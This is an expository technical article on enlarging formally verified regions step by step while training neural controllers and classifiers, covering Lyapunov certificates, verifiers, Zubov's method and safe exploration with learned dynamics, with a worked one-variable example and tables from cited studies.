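# Growing the scope of a guarantee step by step during training

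## What a guarantee covers, and how its scope can grow

Neural networks can fly a drone, keep a car in its lane or classify images. People usually judge a network by running it on many cases and counting the failures. For networks of modest size, a computer can provide stronger evidence by proving that a property holds for every case in some set, including the endless number of cases nobody will ever try. Such a proof is called a guarantee, or certificate. Each one has a stated property (the drone never hits the wall), stated assumptions (the drone moves as the model predicts) and a scope, which is the set of cases it covers.

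Proving a property over a large scope all at once often fails, so several training methods start with a small scope, called the seed, and enlarge it in stages. Depending on the method, the scope may be a region of states, a number of time steps, a range of inputs, or the set of actions a safety filter allows. The ideas come from control theory and neural network verification, and the systems studied are mostly small, such as pendulums, simulated drones, and images of digits.

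### Tests and guarantees

A test result covers only the inputs that somebody tried. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which testing missed an error. A standard attack searched for changes to a picture of a handwritten eight that would make a small image classifier mislabel it, moving no pixel by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 steps and ten random restarts, the worst image the attack found was still classified as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a two.

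Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, report both kinds of evidence side by side. In one of their tasks a simulated drone moves in a vertical plane among five fixed obstacles. A controller from an earlier method, CAP, stayed safe for 50 steps from 99.5% of ten million sampled starting points. The share of the starting region for which they could prove 50-step safety was 0.0%. (Ten million points sounds like plenty, but the drone's state has six coordinates, and spread evenly over six dimensions the sample comes to about 15 values per coordinate.)

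That zero is possible even though the drone plainly doesn't crash from every starting point, because the proving program works with limits that are looser than the truth and may fail to reach any conclusion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one such program, lists three possible verdicts: verified, falsified and unknown. Much of the work in this field aims to turn "unknown" into "verified".

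A guarantee also applies only where its assumptions hold. Wu and colleagues prove properties of a drone whose motion is described by a known neural network, so their proof doesn't cover a real drone that moves differently. When the motion model comes from measurements, the proof usually establishes only that the property holds with some chosen probability.

### Policies, Lyapunov functions and verifiers

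In these control problems, time runs in steps. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and how fast it swings. A policy, or controller, is the rule that picks an action u from the current state, and here it is often a neural network. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Together, the policy and the dynamics form a single map from each state to the next.

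To prove that a system will come to rest at a goal state, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate. A level set contains all states where V is at most some chosen value c. If the dynamics are continuous and V falls at every state of a level set other than the goal, a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it and ends up at the goal. The first property makes the set forward invariant, and the second places it within the region of attraction, the states from which the system is sure to return to the goal. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) bases its whole method on this theorem. The theorem is practical because engineers can prove where the system ends up after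 infinitely many steps by checking a single step from each state in the set.

Verification programs tend to work on boxes, where each coordinate lies between two limits. Even if V falls everywhere in a box, the box may not be a safe place to start, because a state near a corner can move to a lower value of V and still leave the box for a region that has not been checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) solve this problem in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They surround the box with a band wide enough to contain every state outside the box that can be reached from inside it in one step, and let c* be the lowest value of V in the band. If a state in the box has V below c*, the next state has an even lower V, so it cannot lie in the band and must still be in the box. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the part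 of the box with V below c* is forward invariant, even if the whole box is not.

Forward invariance covers all future time, while reachability over K steps covers only those steps. A reachability check computes every state the system could occupy after each step up to K and confirms that none of them is unsafe. Wu and colleagues settle for this weaker guarantee because invariance has proved extremely hard to establish beyond the simplest dynamics, and they call the weaker guarantee a key limitation of their approach.

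A verifier is the program that does the proving. Its basic tool is bound propagation, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network and computes limits that contain every possible output. The limits may also include values that no input produces. If everything within the limits satisfies the property, the proof is done. Otherwise, branch and bound splits the set into smaller pieces, which have tighter limits, and tries again on each one. The verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial can process tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. Other verifiers split on the network's inner units instead of its inputs. The usual unit, a ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged (active) and replaces negative ones with zero (inactive). *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree in which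 each branch fixes one more unit as active or inactive.

### Certify, enlarge, check

The methods all certify a seed, propose a larger scope, and check it. If the check succeeds, the larger scope becomes the current one and the loop starts again. The methods differ mainly in what they do after a failed check.

The simplest method enlarges the verified region until a check fails, then stops. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern for regions of attraction, which is to begin with a small level set, at a value c₁, and verify the extra conditions needed to move up to a larger value c₂. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do much the same with square rings of fixed width around a box they have already verified. They stop at the first ring that fails and never retrain the networks.

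Another option is to keep the old certificate in force and try again later. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, apply this to a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions not shown to be safe. Their algorithm computes a tentative larger safe set from the data so far. Before using this set, it collects fresh data, which play no part in training or in the search for the set, and checks the set against them. The new shield replaces the old one only if the set passes. The check needs fresh data because a set chosen using one batch of data will tend to look safe on that batch whether or not it is.

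Wu and colleagues retrain the controller when the verifier cannot prove safety at step k from some part of the starting region. They add that part to the training loss and continue training for a limited number of rounds, then move on to step k+1 whether or not safety at step k has been proved. Retraining for a later step can undo what the controller learned for an earlier one, so the method stores regions that came close to being unsafe and keeps training on them. As Wu and colleagues point out, completing this schedule does not prove that the controller is safe. They verify the finished controller over the whole horizon afterwards and train extra controllers for the starting regions that fail.

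### An example to work by hand

One state variable is enough to see most of this happen. Let the next state be

x' = 0.5x + x³ + u

with the goal at x = 0, and start with the policy that does nothing, u = 0. Near zero the cubic term hardly matters and the state halves at every step. Far from zero the cubic term takes over and the state runs away.

The Lyapunov function is V(x) = |x|, and the seed is the set of all states with |x| up to 0.5. In the seed, x² is at most 0.25, so |x'| = |x|(0.5 + x²) is at most 0.75|x|. Every step therefore reduces the distance to the goal by at least a quarter, which certifies the seed.

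Now suppose that the only tool for going further is a crude one that knows intervals and nothing else. Take a ring of states with |x| between a and b. The largest next state the ring can produce is 0.5b + b³, from its outer edge, and the smallest |x| in the ring is a. If 0.5b + b³ is below a, then |x| falls at every state in the ring. With rings of width 0.05:

| Ring [a, b] | Largest next state | Must be below | Result |
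|---|---|---|---|
| [0.50, 0.55] | 0.441 | 0.50 | passes |
| [0.55, 0.60] | 0.516 | 0.55 | passes |
| [0.60, 0.65] | 0.5996 | 0.60 | passes, barely |
| [0.65, 0.70] | 0.693 | 0.65 | fails |

So the certificate stops at 0.65, even though the property also holds in the ring that failed the test. The state 0.70 goes to 0.693, and the states below it shrink by more. The test failed because it compares the largest next state from the ring with the smallest current state, and those belong to different points. A ring passes only if every state in it moves past the inner edge in a single step, but the theorem only requires each state to shrink a little.

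As expected from branch and bound, splitting the ring into four unequal pieces certifies it when no single check could. The lower half, [0.65, 0.675], passes with 0.645, but the upper half fails. When the upper half is split in two, [0.675, 0.6875] passes with 0.669 and the rest fails. Splitting that remainder gives two pieces that both pass, the last with 0.693 against 0.69375.

By algebra, |x| falls exactly when 0.5 + x² is below 1, so the true limit is |x| = √0.5, about 0.707. A ring with outer edge b passes only if its width is less than 0.5b − b³, which is about 0.050 at b = 0.65, 0.007 at b = 0.70 and 0.002 at b = 0.705. Close to the limit, each new ring can cover at most about half of the remaining gap, so the certified region approaches 0.707 but never reaches it. A method with fixed steps stops well before that. Ledesma Martin and Pauli remark that adaptive or uneven steps might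 certify larger regions than their fixed steps, as they do in this example.

The same test cannot work at the other end, where the ring starts at a = 0, because no next state has a size below zero. This is one reason seeds tend to come from a different kind of argument than the growth does. Here the seed came from a line of algebra. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a linear controller and a small level set around a resting point of the system. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a tiny neighbourhood of the goal out of the verification.

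The example also shows how invariance differs from K-step safety. Starting at 0.72, just beyond the limit, the state moves to 0.73, 0.76, 0.82, 0.96 and then 1.38. If every state with |x| above 1 is unsafe, a four-step guarantee from this starting point is true, but the system still fails on the fifth step.

### What happens when the policy changes

So far the policy has stood still. Training changes it all the time.

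If the policy changes from u = 0 to u = −0.5x, the linear term cancels, leaving x' = x³, and the true limit rises from 0.707 to 1. Everything certified earlier remains true, but showing this takes a new argument. If the policy changes to u = +0.3x instead, then x' = 0.8x + x³ and the limit drops to √0.2, about 0.447. The old proof is still correct for u = 0, but its guarantee no longer holds for the seed or the rings under the new policy. For example, a state at 0.5 moves to 0.525, then to 0.565, and keeps growing.

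Berkenkamp and colleagues write that "safety is a property of states under a fixed policy". Earlier certificates may therefore no longer hold after any update to the policy, even one that improves the controller. A method that alternates between training and certifying must either recheck the certificates after each update or prove in advance that its updates cannot invalidate them.

Some recent work takes the second route. In the example, among policies of the form u = kx, the seed stays valid for any k between −1.5 and 0.25. A training method that keeps k in that interval can update any number of times without checking the seed again. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) does this for neural networks. It computes a connected region of network weights in which every network meets the specification, makes that region as large as it can, and projects each update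 back into it. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a policy by trial and error. In its tests on small grid worlds, ordinary updates for a new task often destroyed safe behaviour on the old one. The region has to come from bound propagation too, and the bounds these methods use loosen with every extra layer. Looser bounds mean a smaller region, which leaves less room to learn.

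### Why grow in stages at all

If a verifier could handle the full scope at once, growing it in stages would only add work. There are three separate reasons to use stages, and they place quite different requirements on the intermediate certificates.

One reason to grow a guarantee's scope gradually is that it makes a certifiable network easier to train. Gowal and colleagues train image classifiers against worst-case changes of up to ε per pixel, and report that starting at ε = 0 and raising it slowly was "necessary". At ε = 0 the worst case is just the original image, so training begins as an ordinary classification problem and gradually gets harder. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raising ε 2.5 times faster made the original method fail to converge. The faster schedule did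 work with an extra term in the training loss, so a slow schedule is not the only remedy. This use of gradual growth doesn't rely on the intermediate guarantees, which could all be false by the end of training as long as the final network passes its own check.

When the dynamics are unknown, the guarantee has to grow in stages. To prove that a region is safe, the learner needs data from in or near it, and to collect that data without an accident, it must first establish that the system can recover. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore start with a policy that is stable on a small set around the goal. The system takes measurements where it is sure to recover, and these improve the model. The better model supports a proof over a larger region, where the system can then safely collect more data. Every certificate must be true when the system acts on it, since a false one could cause a crash during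 training.

The remaining reason is to reuse checking work. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify only the new ring each time, and the verdict on the inner box carries over because their networks no longer change. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has already found to be impossible. Their method ran up to 1.9 times faster than starting each query from scratch. They prove that an impossible combination stays impossible when the input set gets smaller, but it may become possible when the set gets larger. A verifier can therefore reuse these combinations when it cuts a failed ring into pieces, as in the hand example, but not when it moves from a small region to a bigger one around it.

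Less of an old proof can be reused once the network itself has changed. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the search tree from the old network's proof as the starting point for the new one, so the verifier doesn't have to work out again where to split. It must still prove the property for the new network on every branch.

### What grows in each case

The six cases that follow use different forms of the loop, and not all of them run it in full. For instance, the image classifier is checked exactly only after training, and in the backup-policy case the certified set around the resting point stays fixed while a learned policy extends its reach. Yun and colleagues can also simulate the backup policy for longer, which may extend that reach and cannot reduce it, but adds constraints to the calculation that picks each action.

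| Case | Seed | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Known system (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | The box of states from training | The region of states where V provably falls |
| Unknown dynamics (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | A small set where an initial policy is stable | The region of attraction, as the model improves |
| Verified horizon (Wu and colleagues) | One step from the starting region | The number of time steps, K |
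| Image classifier (Gowal and colleagues) | The unchanged image, ε = 0 | The largest change allowed to each pixel, ε |
| Shield (Hashimoto and colleagues) | An initial safe set and its allowed actions | The safe set, and with it the allowed actions |
| Backup policy (Yun and colleagues) | A certified set around a resting point | The states from which the backup policy safely reaches that set |

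## Growing a certified region around a known system

When engineers know exactly how a system moves, they can simulate it from any state and try to prove a property over any region. How far a certificate can then grow depends on the size of the region where the controller works and on how closely the level sets of the Lyapunov function V fit that region. Poor fit prompted this line of research. Engineers often choose a quadratic V, whose level sets are ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions), and the largest ellipse that fits inside an irregular region can miss much of it. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) replaced the quadratic with a neural network and trained it until its level sets took on the shape of the region.

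### Reshaping the level sets

Their method keeps the controller fixed and changes only V. They define V(x) as the squared length of a network's output and build every layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. This makes V zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, however training changes the weights, so they only have to check that V falls at every step.

Each round starts from a certified set, the largest level set on which V provably decreases, with boundary V = c. The algorithm samples states from a larger level set, with boundary V = αc for some α > 1, and simulates each one for a fixed number of steps. It labels a state safe if the simulation ends in the certified set, because that state is sure to reach the goal, and labels the others unsafe for now. Training then pushes V below a fixed threshold at the safe states and above it at the unsafe ones, with a heavy penalty wherever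 V fails to decrease at a safe state. The algorithm then certifies the largest level set it can for the new V before starting the next round.

The certification checks V at the points of a grid. Suppose the one-step change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. If V drops by more than Lτ at every grid point, it also drops everywhere in between. Take the one-variable system from the previous section, x' = 0.5x + x³ with V = |x|, on the states up to 0.65. L is about 0.77, so with τ = 0.01, V must drop by more than 0.0077 at every grid point. The outermost point passes, with a drop of 0.050. Points within about 0.015 of zero fail because V is too small there to drop by the required amount. Nearly every method in this section has the same problem at the goal, and the usual solution is to leave a small area around it unproved.

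Richards and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. After 18 rounds, the certified set covered most of the true region, more than with a quadratic or polynomial V. The polynomial was at a disadvantage because the tool that computed it could not represent the limit on the motor. The set did not grow steadily, since V could pass the check at a state in one round and fail there in a later one, most often near the goal. The method never counts an unsafe state as safe, but it does not guarantee that the certified set will grow or ever fill the true region.

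Because the controller and the dynamics never change here, a state that an early V proved safe is still safe even if the set later shrinks and the final V no longer covers it. This no longer holds when training also changes the controller, as it does in most later methods. For instance, in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) enlarge the training set with a similar multiplier while training the controller and a model of partly unknown dynamics, but their solver could check only a simplified case.

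### Checking one ring at a time

Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid the problem by finishing all the training before any growth begins. They first teach a small network to copy a standard linear controller, then fit V to it, and then train the two together. During training, they use a gradient search to look for states where V fails to fall and add those states to the training data. Both networks are final once a solver has verified the whole training box.

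The growth algorithm is short:

1. Start with the verified box, in which every coordinate lies between −d and d.
2. Take the ring between d and d + Δ, and cut it into rectangular cells.
3. In each cell, compute an upper limit on V(next state) − V(current state).
4. If the limit is negative in every cell, add Δ to d and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. Around the final box, find c*, the lowest value of V in the band of states that the system could reach in one step from inside the box.

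In step 3 the solver represents each network exactly, with an on/off variable for every ReLU that could be active or inactive, and replaces the dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds. The guarantee covers the states in the final box where V is below c*. The system never leaves this set, for the reason given in the previous section. A larger box moves the band outwards, which usually raises c* and so enlarges the certified set.

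The experiments cover a pendulum and a car that follows a circular path. The best neural V on the pendulum was a PLNet, a network designed to keep V between two quadratic functions, here 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance to the goal. The table gives means over five runs, and "half-width" is the final d.

| System and function | Area before growth | Area after growth | Half-width, from start to end |
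|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, PLNet | 132 | 821 | 12 to 28.2 |
| Pendulum, quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12 to 27.2 |
| Pendulum, plain network | 40 | 194 | 12 to 26.2 |
| Path tracking, PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 3 to 4.0 |
| Path tracking, quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 3 to 6.4 |
| Path tracking, plain network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 3 to 3.8 |

On the pendulum, all three functions passed the ring test out to roughly the same distance, and the PLNet won because its level set filled more of the box. On path tracking, the PLNet started slightly ahead of the quadratic but ended with less than half the area, because its rings began to fail much sooner. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic generalizes better outside the training region there. That seems right, and it points to a weakness of growth without retraining. Training does little to shape a network far outside the training region, while a quadratic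 has the same shape at every scale, so its level set grows by the same factor as its box. In the best quadratic run on the pendulum, the area grew from 60.5 to 377.8, a factor of (30/12)², and growth stopped at 30 only because the experiment tested no larger box.

Simple shapes also did better in a further test. Ledesma Martin and Pauli fixed the lower bowl and varied the upper one. On the pendulum, the tightest pair of bowls, which forces the level sets to be nearly round, gave an area of 1,511, and the loosest gave 232. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern makes geometric sense, because a long thin set touches the side of a square box while most of the box is still empty. Ledesma Martin and Pauli add that training can fail if the bowls are too close together.

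These are small problems. Both systems have two state variables, and the PLNet has 342 parameters and the controller 177. The pendulum's motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so it can lift the pendulum from any angle. Training, checking and growing together took a little over four minutes on a desktop processor. Because the solver skips a small neighbourhood of the goal, the method can prove at most "practical" stability, meaning that the system ends up close to the goal and stays there, but does not necessarily converge to it.

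### An exact description of the region

When a ring fails, the failure doesn't show whether the controller stops working there or V merely has the wrong shape. Knowing what the ideal V would look like helps to separate the two. Control theorists call it a maximal Lyapunov function, and *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as one whose level sets together fill the entire region of attraction. One way to build it is to add up the squared distance from the goal over the system's whole future. The total is finite for states that converge and infinite for those that don't. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a function that grows to infinity near the boundary is hard to approximate numerically, so Zubov's method maps it into the range from 0 to 1.

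The one-variable system makes this concrete. Its true limit is |x| = √0.5, about 0.7071. From a start at 0.5, the states run 0.5, 0.375, 0.24, 0.13 and so on, and they add up to 1.39. A start closer to the limit lingers there before it heads for zero, so its total is larger. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a version of Zubov's equation for systems that move in steps. If each step contributes its distance |x|, the equation becomes

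W(x) − W(x') = (1 − exp(−|x|)) (1 − W(x'))

and the solution is W = 1 − exp(−total).

| Start | Total distance over all steps | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 2.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 4.85 | 0.992 |
| 0.707 | 9.13 | 0.9999 |
| √0.5 and beyond | infinite | 1 |

Every level set of W below 1 lies inside the region of attraction, and the sets fill the region as the level approaches 1. The ring check in the previous section stopped at 0.65, which corresponds to a level of 0.93.

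In continuous time the state x moves with velocity f(x), and the rate at which W changes along the motion is the product ∇W(x)·f(x), where ∇W is the gradient of W. Zubov's theorem concerns a set A and a smooth function W with W(0) = 0, with values strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A, and with W tending to 1 at the edge of A. If W also satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, then A is exactly the region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to make the left side negative, and so it can settle for part of the region. Zubov's equation also fixes how fast W must fall at every point, and this extra demand is what ties W to the true boundary.

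### Enlarging the training box

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to train a controller and a function V together while the region grows. The controller and the region that V has to describe both keep changing during training.

They build some of the requirements into the networks. V always lies between 0 and 1. The controller cannot exceed the limits of the motors, and at the goal it always outputs the input that holds the system still. Li and colleagues found that the released code of two earlier methods violated this last condition. In one case the controller applied a force of 0.37 at a goal where the correct force was zero. The goal was therefore not a resting point of the system, and the guarantee of convergence to it could not hold.

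The first stage produces a controller that almost always works and a V close to Zubov's function. The most important choices at this stage are which states to train on and how large a box to draw them from.

To choose training states, Li and colleagues treat the set where V is below some c close to 1 as the current estimate of the region. Half of each batch comes from inside this set and half from places where V is close to 1. If all the training states lie outside, the estimated region tends to collapse towards the goal, and if they all lie inside, nothing pushes it to grow. Random sampling gives the right mixture only in low dimensions. For the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state variables, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly every random state would land outside. The algorithm therefore starts from random points and moves them by gradient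 steps until they reach the required part of the space.

The box starts small. Periodically, the algorithm simulates trajectories from inside the current box and keeps the ones that converge. It sets the new sides of the box to the lowest and highest values each coordinate takes along these trajectories, then stretches the box by a constant factor. The stretch lets the box grow even when a system heads straight for the goal and never swings outwards. If no trajectory converges for many iterations, the box is enlarged by hand. For the cart-pole, the box grew from ±0.4 in every coordinate to ±4.8, ±3.6, ±13.2 and ±13.2.

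Training V on the true values of Zubov's function would require following each trajectory until it converges. Li and colleagues instead simulate each trajectory briefly, often for about 50 one-millisecond steps, and use the current V at the endpoint in place of simulating the rest. Other terms in the training loss penalize violations of Zubov's equation, train the controller to make V decrease, and keep V near 1 at the edge of a box twice the size.

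The second stage is counterexample-guided training. A gradient search looks for states where V does not decrease, and the worst of them are added to the training data. The networks train until the search finds no such states for a set number of rounds. An extra penalty limits how much the level sets shift during this stage. Earlier methods used this kind of training from the beginning, which requires a carefully chosen starting point because violations otherwise appear faster than training can remove them.

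### Certificates during training and after it

The first stage does not certify any of the boxes it passes through. The algorithm enlarges the box when simulated trajectories converge, and a verifier checks only the final networks. This is acceptable here because the whole process runs in simulation, so a mistake about an intermediate region harms nobody.

Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, certify the region during training. They train the controller and V until an exact solver finds no violation in a chosen level set. They then find the largest cube that fits inside it, take gradient steps that enlarge the cube in directions that should not make violations worse, and train and prove again. This full loop of certifying, enlarging and checking took 250 minutes on the pendulum, compared with 24 for a proof over a fixed region. The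 proofs apply to a neural network that imitates the pendulum's motion, not to the equations themselves. Wang and colleagues remark that starting with a small region and enlarging it "gave more stable convergence", but they give no figures.

A third way to combine the two is to make the verifier's calculation part of the training loss. Counterexample-guided training removes violations at single points, but the limits a verifier computes over whole boxes can stay loose, which makes the final proof slow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train directly on those limits. They divide a fixed region into boxes, compute an upper limit on the violation in each box, and adjust the networks to push the limits below zero. After every pass, they split the boxes that still fail. For a drone with six state variables moving in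 a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

Training with this method increases the proved share of a fixed region, though that share can also shrink. Shi and colleagues point out that further training may create new violations in boxes that had already passed, which the algorithm must then split again. By the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes in every system tested passed without further splitting. The verifier finished the rest, and it saved time by starting from the boxes that training had already split. For the planar drone, the proof took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier method, and the certified region was about 16 times as large. A harder version, in which the controller receives only part of the state and the proof covers eight variables, took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9.

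These proofs work in more dimensions than those of Li and colleagues, but they cover discrete-time systems. In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the product of the gradient of V and the velocity, and bounds on products are loose.

### Proving the final result

Li and colleagues also exclude a region from their proof, but they define it as the set where V is below a level c₁, close to zero. They choose a second level, c₂, close to 1. The verifier must show that V decreases at every state in the box between the two levels, and that the motion points inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the side of the box. The system therefore cannot leave either level set once inside it, and every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time.

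Earlier methods often excluded a small rectangle around the goal, so they didn't show what happens once the system enters it. Here the excluded core is a level set, which the system can't leave once inside. In the examples that Li and colleagues list, the core took up less than 0.1% of the whole region, and 0.003% for the cart-pole. As with the ring method, the proof shows that the system gets near the goal and stays there, but not that it settles exactly at the goal.

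Finding the best c₁ and c₂ used to require running the whole verification many times with different values. The new procedure adjusts them during a single run. When the verifier cannot verify a piece of the space, it searches there for a real violation. If it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state. The pieces it has already verified remain valid because the claim now covers fewer states.

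Proofs for the two-dimensional systems took three to four seconds each, while dReal, the solver used in earlier work on continuous-time systems, took between about two minutes and eleven hours. The proof for the cart-pole took 76,443 seconds (about 21 hours), roughly ten times as long as its training, and dReal returned no answer for that system.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the space differently. It uses the pieces on which a ReLU network is linear, so the gradient of V is constant on each piece. The verifier lists all the pieces and can confirm that V is positive on each one by checking only its corners. The dynamics are then the only nonlinear function left to bound. In the paper's illustration, a network with eight units cuts a square into 16 pieces, ten of which contain violations. The verifier returns these as counterexamples, and training continues.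 The paper also proves that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out violations for every network.

### How much larger the regions are

Li and colleagues compared their regions with those of three earlier methods, over five runs each. The table shows the best of the three earlier methods for each system. PVTOL is a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically.

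| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 24 | 122 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 50 | 19,100 |
| Planar drone | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million |

The increases in the last rows look larger than they are because volume multiplies the increase in width across every dimension. A six-dimensional region with 150,000 times the volume is only about seven times as wide in each direction. For the cart-pole, 330 times the volume means a little over four times the width.

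Much of the gain seems to come from the growing box. Shi and colleagues, whose method is one of the three, train the strong-motor pendulum in a fixed box with an area of 576. Their certified region fills 505 of it, so no improvement in training could have reached 2,947 in that box. For path tracking, the cart-pole and the planar drone, the regions in the right-hand column are also larger than the entire box that Shi and colleagues used. The earlier methods could also have used a bigger box. Li and colleagues argue that the right size is hard to guess in advance and takes a lot of tuning, which is plausible, but they don't report running an earlier method on one of their final boxes.

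Their ablation study, in which they remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, doesn't settle the matter either. It covers the cart-pole and the planar drone:

| Version | Formal proof | Search for violations | Sampled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in place of guided sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
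| Full method, cart-pole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full method, planar drone | not achieved for the full region | 100% | 100% |

Without the guided sampling, or without the first stage, no run produced a controller that passed the simulation test, let alone anything a verifier could accept. So both parts are necessary on these two systems. Every version in the table kept the expanding box, so the study shows that growth alone isn't enough, but not how much it contributed to the success.

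The "first stage only" row shows the gap between tests and guarantees. Every sampled trajectory converged, but a gradient search still found states where V did not decrease. The controller may well have been fine at those states, but V could not be used to prove it.

### Weaker evidence in higher dimensions

As the number of state variables rises, Li and colleagues have to fall back on weaker kinds of evidence.

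| System | State variables | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four systems, including the pendulum and path tracking | 2 | Formal proof | Every trajectory from the region ends up in the small core |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Formal proof | The same |
| Planar drone, inner set V ≤ 0.2 | 6 | Formal proof | The drone never leaves this set |
| Planar drone, PVTOL and ducted fan, full regions | 6 | Gradient search | The search found no violation |
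| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million sampled trajectories | All of them converged |

For the planar drone, they proved only that V decreases within an extremely thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This shows that the drone cannot cross the shell from the inside, but not whether a drone inside the set approaches the hover point. The proof took 209,504 seconds, or more than two days.

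The sizes of these two regions are not directly comparable. A search found no violations in the planar drone's region of 6.6 million, but Shi and colleagues have a formal proof for their region of about 54, so only the smaller region is guaranteed. In twelve dimensions, the first stage reliably gives a working controller, but even after long counterexample-guided training, a longer search with more restarts often still finds violations.

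*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates statistically how bad the worst violation could be, which gives more assurance than a search that finds no violation but less than a formal proof. It runs many random searches for the states where V falls most slowly or even rises. It then uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to compute an upper confidence limit on the true maximum change in V from the highest values found. If this limit is below zero, the level set passes. The method starts from a small set certified by a separate analysis and uses bisection to find the largest level set that passes.

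Zanotta and colleagues handled a system with 500 state variables this way at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, though their V was much simpler than a neural network. The confidence figure assumes that the searches explored the space well enough to come near the worst state. In general, nobody can confirm this from a finite number of samples, so Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate. If every search misses a narrow peak where V rises, the method can accept a region that contains it.

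## Growing a certified region while the dynamics are being learned

The methods in the previous section can simulate the system from any state, including states where it would crash. An engineer with a real machine and only a rough model can't do this, and can safely take measurements only inside the region already certified. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that the region and the model therefore depend on each other.

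In their 2017 method, which also trains the policy, Berkenkamp and colleagues write the dynamics as f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u). Here h is the engineer's model, which might come from textbook physics, and g is its unknown error. Applying action u in state x and observing the next state gives a noisy measurement of f(x, u). Subtracting h(x, u) leaves a noisy measurement of g(x, u).

### Predictions with error bars

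To estimate g where they have no measurements, they use a Gaussian process (GP), which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the GP models the value of g at each point as a random number with a bell-shaped distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at any two points are correlated, and with most kernels, closer points are more strongly correlated. After some measurements, the GP gives a best estimate μ of g and a standard deviation σ for every combination of state and action. Because each measurement mainly narrows down g at nearby points, σ is small near the data and large elsewhere.

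The confidence interval runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, and everything depends on the multiplier β. The safety proof needs a β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie inside the intervals at every state and action, after every measurement, all at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements taken so far could have given about g. B is an upper limit on how complicated g is, as measured by a quantity called its RKHS norm. A function that wiggles a lot compared with what the kernel expects has a large norm. The engineer has to supply B in advance.

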